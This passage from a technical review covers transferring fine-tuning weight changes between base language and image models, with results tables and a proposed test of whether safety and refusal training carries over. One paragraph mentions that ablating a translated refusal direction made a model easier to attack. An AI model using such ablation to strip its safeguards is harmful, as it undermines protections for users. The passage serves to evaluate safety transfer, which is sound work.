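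| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6% | 19.3% | 66.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 base + Llama 3 chat training | 79.8% | 29.9% | 65.1% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 chat | 86.5% | 50.3% | 72.9% | 80.5% |

In competition mathematics, scores depended far more on the chat training than on the base model. Both bases scored about 29% with Llama 3's chat training, and 45% and 50% with Llama 3.1's. If refusal works the same way, moving safety training to a new base would carry over the old model's weaknesses to jailbreaks along with its refusals.

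Lin and colleagues also transferred the weight changes from the training stages of Tülu 3, a public chat version of Llama 3.1, to the Llama 3 base. Adding the changes from training on example answers raised the base model's score on school mathematics from 55.6% to 71.8%. The score reached 81.1% when the changes also included preference training, and 85.1% when they also included reinforcement learning. All three stages can also teach refusal, so the method at least works on the kinds of training that matter for safety.

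### Is Llama 3.1 a descendant of Llama 3?

Neither study establishes that Llama 3.1 continues from Llama 3. Cao and colleagues call it an "updated" base, which they define to cover both continued and entirely new pretraining. Lin and colleagues treat the two models as versions.

The weights themselves can provide evidence. One kind of lineage test uses the fact that the order of hidden units is arbitrary:

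1. Compare each hidden unit in one model with the unit in the same position in the other, and average the similarities.
2. Shuffle the units of one model at random and calculate the average again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, and count how often a shuffled order scores at least as high as the real one.

If the models started from separate random weights, unit 50 in one has no more reason to resemble unit 50 in the other than unit 51. The real order should then score no better than a typical shuffle. The test turns the count into a p-value:

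*p* = (1 + shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + all shuffles)

If the real order scores better than all 999 shuffles, *p* is 0.001, which is strong evidence against the two models having been initialized separately. Traces of a shared initialization can survive long further training, as Zhu and colleagues found with Llama 2.

A low *p* establishes common ancestry, but not direct descent. Two models could get a low *p* if they branched from a partly trained checkpoint, or if they started from the same random weights and kept some resemblance. To show that one model was trained from the other's final checkpoint, an investigator would need the developer's training records or intermediate checkpoints. A high *p* doesn't rule out common ancestry, because a developer can reorder a model's units without changing its outputs.

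There is some indirect evidence that the two Llama bases share coordinates. Cao and colleagues found a notable similarity between the changes that chat training made to the two models, and attributed it to shared training data. Shared data alone would probably not produce this similarity if corresponding units were in different positions. Direct addition also worked well for Llama, but it lowers accuracy in the separately pretrained image models discussed below.

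### Descent does not guarantee transfer

Lin and colleagues ran a controlled test on five checkpoints from the pretraining of one model, OLMo 2 7B. Three came from the long first stage and two from the short second stage, which used better data with more mathematics and science. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added each resulting weight change to the other four checkpoints. The table gives scores in school mathematics.

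| Change added | Stage 1, step 300,000 | Stage 1, step 600,000 | Stage 1, step 929,000 | Stage 2, step 6,000 | Stage 2, step 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 19.4% | 24.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| From stage 1, step 300,000 | – | 26.6% | 32.0% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| From stage 1, step 600,000 | 19.0% | – | 39.8% | 25.9% | 17.3% |
| From stage 1, step 929,000 | 14.3% | 25.0% | – | 68.6% | 70.3% |
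| From stage 2, step 6,000 | 11.8% | 18.0% | 22.6% | – | 77.1% |
| From stage 2, step 12,000 | 11.9% | 16.0% | 24.0% | 72.9% | – |
| Direct fine-tuning | 45.1% | 50.7% | 60.4% | 75.7% | 75.5% |

Applying the fine-tuning change from step 300,000 to the final checkpoint cut its score from 65.5% to 19.6%, even though every later checkpoint descends from every earlier one. Between the two stage 2 checkpoints, transfer worked about as well as direct fine-tuning, and slightly better in one direction.

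Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two bases have linear mode connectivity. They infer this from which transfers succeeded and do not report loss barriers. Connectivity cannot be the whole explanation, because the barrier between two checkpoints is the same in both directions, while transfer worked in only one. The change from the end of stage 1 helped both stage 2 checkpoints, but neither of their changes helped the checkpoint from the end of stage 1. Lin and colleagues also observe that stronger bases make better use of a transferred change. Perhaps the later changes build on mathematical skills that the earlier checkpoints had not yet learned.

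How far back a transfer works also depends on what the training taught. When the researchers added the final model's full chat training to the checkpoint at the end of stage 1, its score for following instructions rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, close to the chat model's 75.6%. The mathematics-only change from the final checkpoint had not helped the same stage 1 checkpoint. Refusal training could transfer to earlier checkpoints than mathematics training does, or only to later ones, so a developer would have to measure it separately.

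### Separately pretrained bases with the same architecture

When two bases share an architecture but not a pretrained checkpoint, the old weight change must be translated. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani et al., 2025) extends the reordering idea of *Git Re-Basin* to task vectors. Its method, TransFusion, pairs the two bases' attention heads by the singular values of their matrices, which reordering does not affect. It then matches the units inside each pair, applies that reordering to the task vector, and adds the result to the new base. The method needs no data or gradients, and the same reordering works for every task vector from the old base. But reordering cannot undo rotations, and in tests on four image tasks, TransFusion raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 5.0 percentage points.

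GradFix, from Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, does not look for matching units. It uses a few labelled examples to calculate the gradient *g* of the new base's loss, then keeps only the parts of the old change that should reduce that loss:

keep τ_i if it has the same sign as −g_i; otherwise set it to zero

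Suppose the old change is (0.4, −0.3, 0.2) and the gradient is (−1, −2, 0.5). To first order, adding the whole change raises the loss by −0.4 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.3. GradFix keeps only the first entry, which lowers the loss by 0.4. With several examples, GradFix chooses the gradient sign for each weight by a vote across the examples.

This guarantee would hold for any starting vector, even a random one, so some of the benefit may come from the labelled examples rather than the old fine-tuning. With one example per class, GradFix raised average accuracy on five image tasks from 54.5% to 64.5%. Flipping the conflicting entries instead of deleting them gave 64.2%, even though that version takes every sign from the new gradients and only the sizes from the old change. The old change still seems to help, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reached only about 60%.

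Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, start from how training produces a weight change. In a layer that multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix, each step of gradient descent adds the product of two vectors, so the total is:

τ = −Σ η × gᵀx

Here η is the learning rate, *x* is the layer's input, and *g* is now the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The columns of τ therefore use the coordinates of the inputs, and the rows use those of the outputs. If the new model keeps an input feature in coordinate 2 instead of coordinate 1, the corresponding change must move from column 1 to column 2. Their method, BiCo, translates both sides:

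new change = R_outᵀ × τ × R_in

BiCo runs both bases on a small labelled set. It finds the rotation R_in that best aligns their activations and the rotation R_out that best aligns their gradients. With 100 examples, translating only the inputs gave 61.2% accuracy, slightly below the untouched new base. Translating only the outputs gave 70.5%, and translating both gave 79.7%.

Son and colleagues compared the methods on two separately pretrained versions of CLIP. The scores are averages over eight image tasks. GradFix and BiCo used five labelled examples per class. The last column is the share of the improvement from full fine-tuning that each method recovered.

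| Method | What it needs besides the weights | Accuracy | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base alone | – | 62.2% | 0% |
| Direct addition | Nothing | 54.2% | None |
| TransFusion | Nothing | 63.7% | 5% |
| GradFix | Labelled examples, gradients from the new base | 70.8% | 28% |
| BiCo | Labelled examples, activations and gradients from both bases | 80.0% | 58% |
| Fine-tuning the new base | The full training set | 92.9% | 100% |

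Evidence from language models is more limited. TransFusion improved results on four text tasks by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but the tests used CLIP's text encoder, which does not generate text. GradFix recovered about a third of the gain when it moved changes from T5 to FLAN-T5, a version trained to follow instructions. Those two models may be related, which would make the transfer easier.

### Bases with different widths or depths

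If the new base is wider, the change cannot be added directly because the matrices have different sizes. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) describes Theseus, which uses the same kind of two-sided translation as BiCo but lines up output activations instead of gradients. The translation needs only unlabelled examples and forward passes through the two bases, but the researchers then used labelled validation data to choose the strength of the change.

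Moving changes from one CLIP model to a wider one raised average accuracy from 58.8% to 64.6% with one batch of 32 examples, and to 69.5% with 50 batches. Full fine-tuning reached 90.4%, so the 50-batch version recovered about a third of the gain from fine-tuning. Sending a random change through the same translation added at most 0.4 points, which is good evidence that the improvement came from the content of the old change.

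Theseus also moved changes from a T5 language model with three billion weights to a smaller one. Using 100 batches of data, accuracy on five text tasks rose from 81.9% to 85.8%, but the researchers trained a new output layer for each test, which could have made up for an imperfect transfer. A developer who adds a safety change directly to a chat model would not have this help.

Models of different depths need a further step to match their layers. Theseus adds layers to the smaller model by averaging neighbouring ones. This method is crude, and the smaller model's accuracy falls to 8.5%, but the translated change still raised the larger model's accuracy from 73.6% to 80.2%.

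In October 2026, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, avoided translating weights altogether. Their method, ARIADNE, copies the effect of fine-tuning on the activations:

1. Run the old base, its fine-tuned version and the new base on the same examples.
2. Match each layer of the new base to the old layer at about the same relative depth.
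3. Record how fine-tuning changed the old layer's activations, and rotate that change into the new model's coordinates. Call the result D.
4. Find a weight change ΔW for one matrix in the new layer that reproduces D.

If H contains the inputs to that matrix, the last step minimizes:

‖HΔW − D‖² + λ × ‖ΔW‖²

The second term keeps the change small. Matrices with a bias also receive a constant shift. The solution has an exact formula, so no training is necessary. The default version uses neither labels nor gradients, but a variant finds the rotation from gradients, which requires labels.

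The table shows results for moving changes from a smaller CLIP model to a larger one that differs in both width and depth. Each method used ten batches of examples.

| Method | Accuracy | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| New base alone | 73.9% | 0% |
| Theseus | 75.6% | 8% |
| BiCo | 77.1% | 15% |
| ARIADNE | 84.5% | 52% |
| ARIADNE with gradients | 86.5% | 61% |
| Fine-tuning the new base | 94.6% | 100% |

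ARIADNE also took 53 seconds per task, while Theseus and BiCo each took more than half an hour. In the opposite direction, from the larger model to the smaller one, ARIADNE recovered 46% of the gain, BiCo recovered 4%, and Theseus recovered nothing.

The table makes the ranking look more certain than it is. On the same pair of architectures, Theseus reached 80.2% in its own study and BiCo reached 83.2%. The studies differ in details such as how they chose the strength of the change, and each newer study reports lower scores for earlier methods than the original studies did. It is safer to conclude that these methods recover part of an image model's fine-tuning, often between a third and two thirds at best.

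To transfer safety training with ARIADNE, the developer would have to include harmful requests among the examples, though not written refusals. ARIADNE can only copy what fine-tuning changed on the inputs it is given, and harmless questions would reveal little about refusal. GradFix and BiCo calculate a loss, so they would also need examples of the desired answers.

### Does any of this evidence concern safety?

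The main experiments on TransFusion, GradFix, BiCo and Theseus measured classification accuracy, apart from one summarization test of Theseus. The image experiments on ARIADNE also measured only accuracy. None of these experiments measured refusal, wrongful refusal or resistance to jailbreaks, and neither did Cao and colleagues or Lin and colleagues.

High general scores are a poor substitute for safety tests, because a chat model can lose much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests while keeping almost all of its ability. An instruction-following test could even mislead, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones better. The transferred Llama 3.1 model beat both official chat models on that test, but the test does not measure whether the model would refuse to help with a weapon.

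Two other papers address refusal more directly, but neither settles the question. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that removing a refusal direction translated from another architecture made a model easier to attack, while removing a random direction did not. This method changes activations, and a full safety vector may not transfer as well. *CNT* (2026) proposes copying selected neurons from a safety-trained donor into a less safe model, but this requires a compatible donor, such as the model's own chat version.

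### A test for transferred safety

A test of whether safety training has transferred must separate its effect from that of chat training in general. Pretraining text can contain conversations in which an assistant refuses, so a new base may decline harmful requests as soon as it learns to answer like a chat model. Some of the refusal measured after a transfer might therefore come from the new base.

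Let B be the old base, C its chat model, and U a second chat model that a developer trains from B in the same way but without the safety examples. To keep the amount of training equal, harmless questions with answers of similar length and style would replace those examples. If N is the new base, the developer would build two models:

without safety = N + (U − B)

with safety = N + (C − B)

Their weights differ by exactly C − U, which is a safety vector. If R is the refusal rate on harmful requests, the share of the safety effect that transferred is:

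[R(with safety) − R(without safety)] / [R(C) − R(U)]

Suppose the old chat model, C, refuses 90% of harmful requests and U refuses 20%, a difference of 70 points. On the new base, the model refuses 80% with the safety edit and 45% without it, a difference of 35 points, so half of the effect transferred. Comparing only the 80% with C's 90% would make the transfer look nearly complete.

A third model would replace C − U with a random vector of the same length in every layer. If it refuses as often as the model given C − U, the extra refusals probably come from general damage. As with any other safety edit, all the models should also be evaluated on harmless requests, ability tests and adaptive attacks.

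When a method uses examples, the developer should run two more controls, fine-tuning the new base directly on the same examples and putting a random vector through the same translation or mask. If GradFix received written refusals, for instance, the new model might learn to refuse from their gradients alone. The harmful requests in the final test should also cover different topics from those in the examples.

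Repeating the test on a series of checkpoints, as Lin and colleagues did for mathematics, would show how much more pretraining the base model can undergo before a safety vector stops working. It would also show whether refusal stops transferring before ordinary ability does, a failure that a developer who tested only ability would miss.
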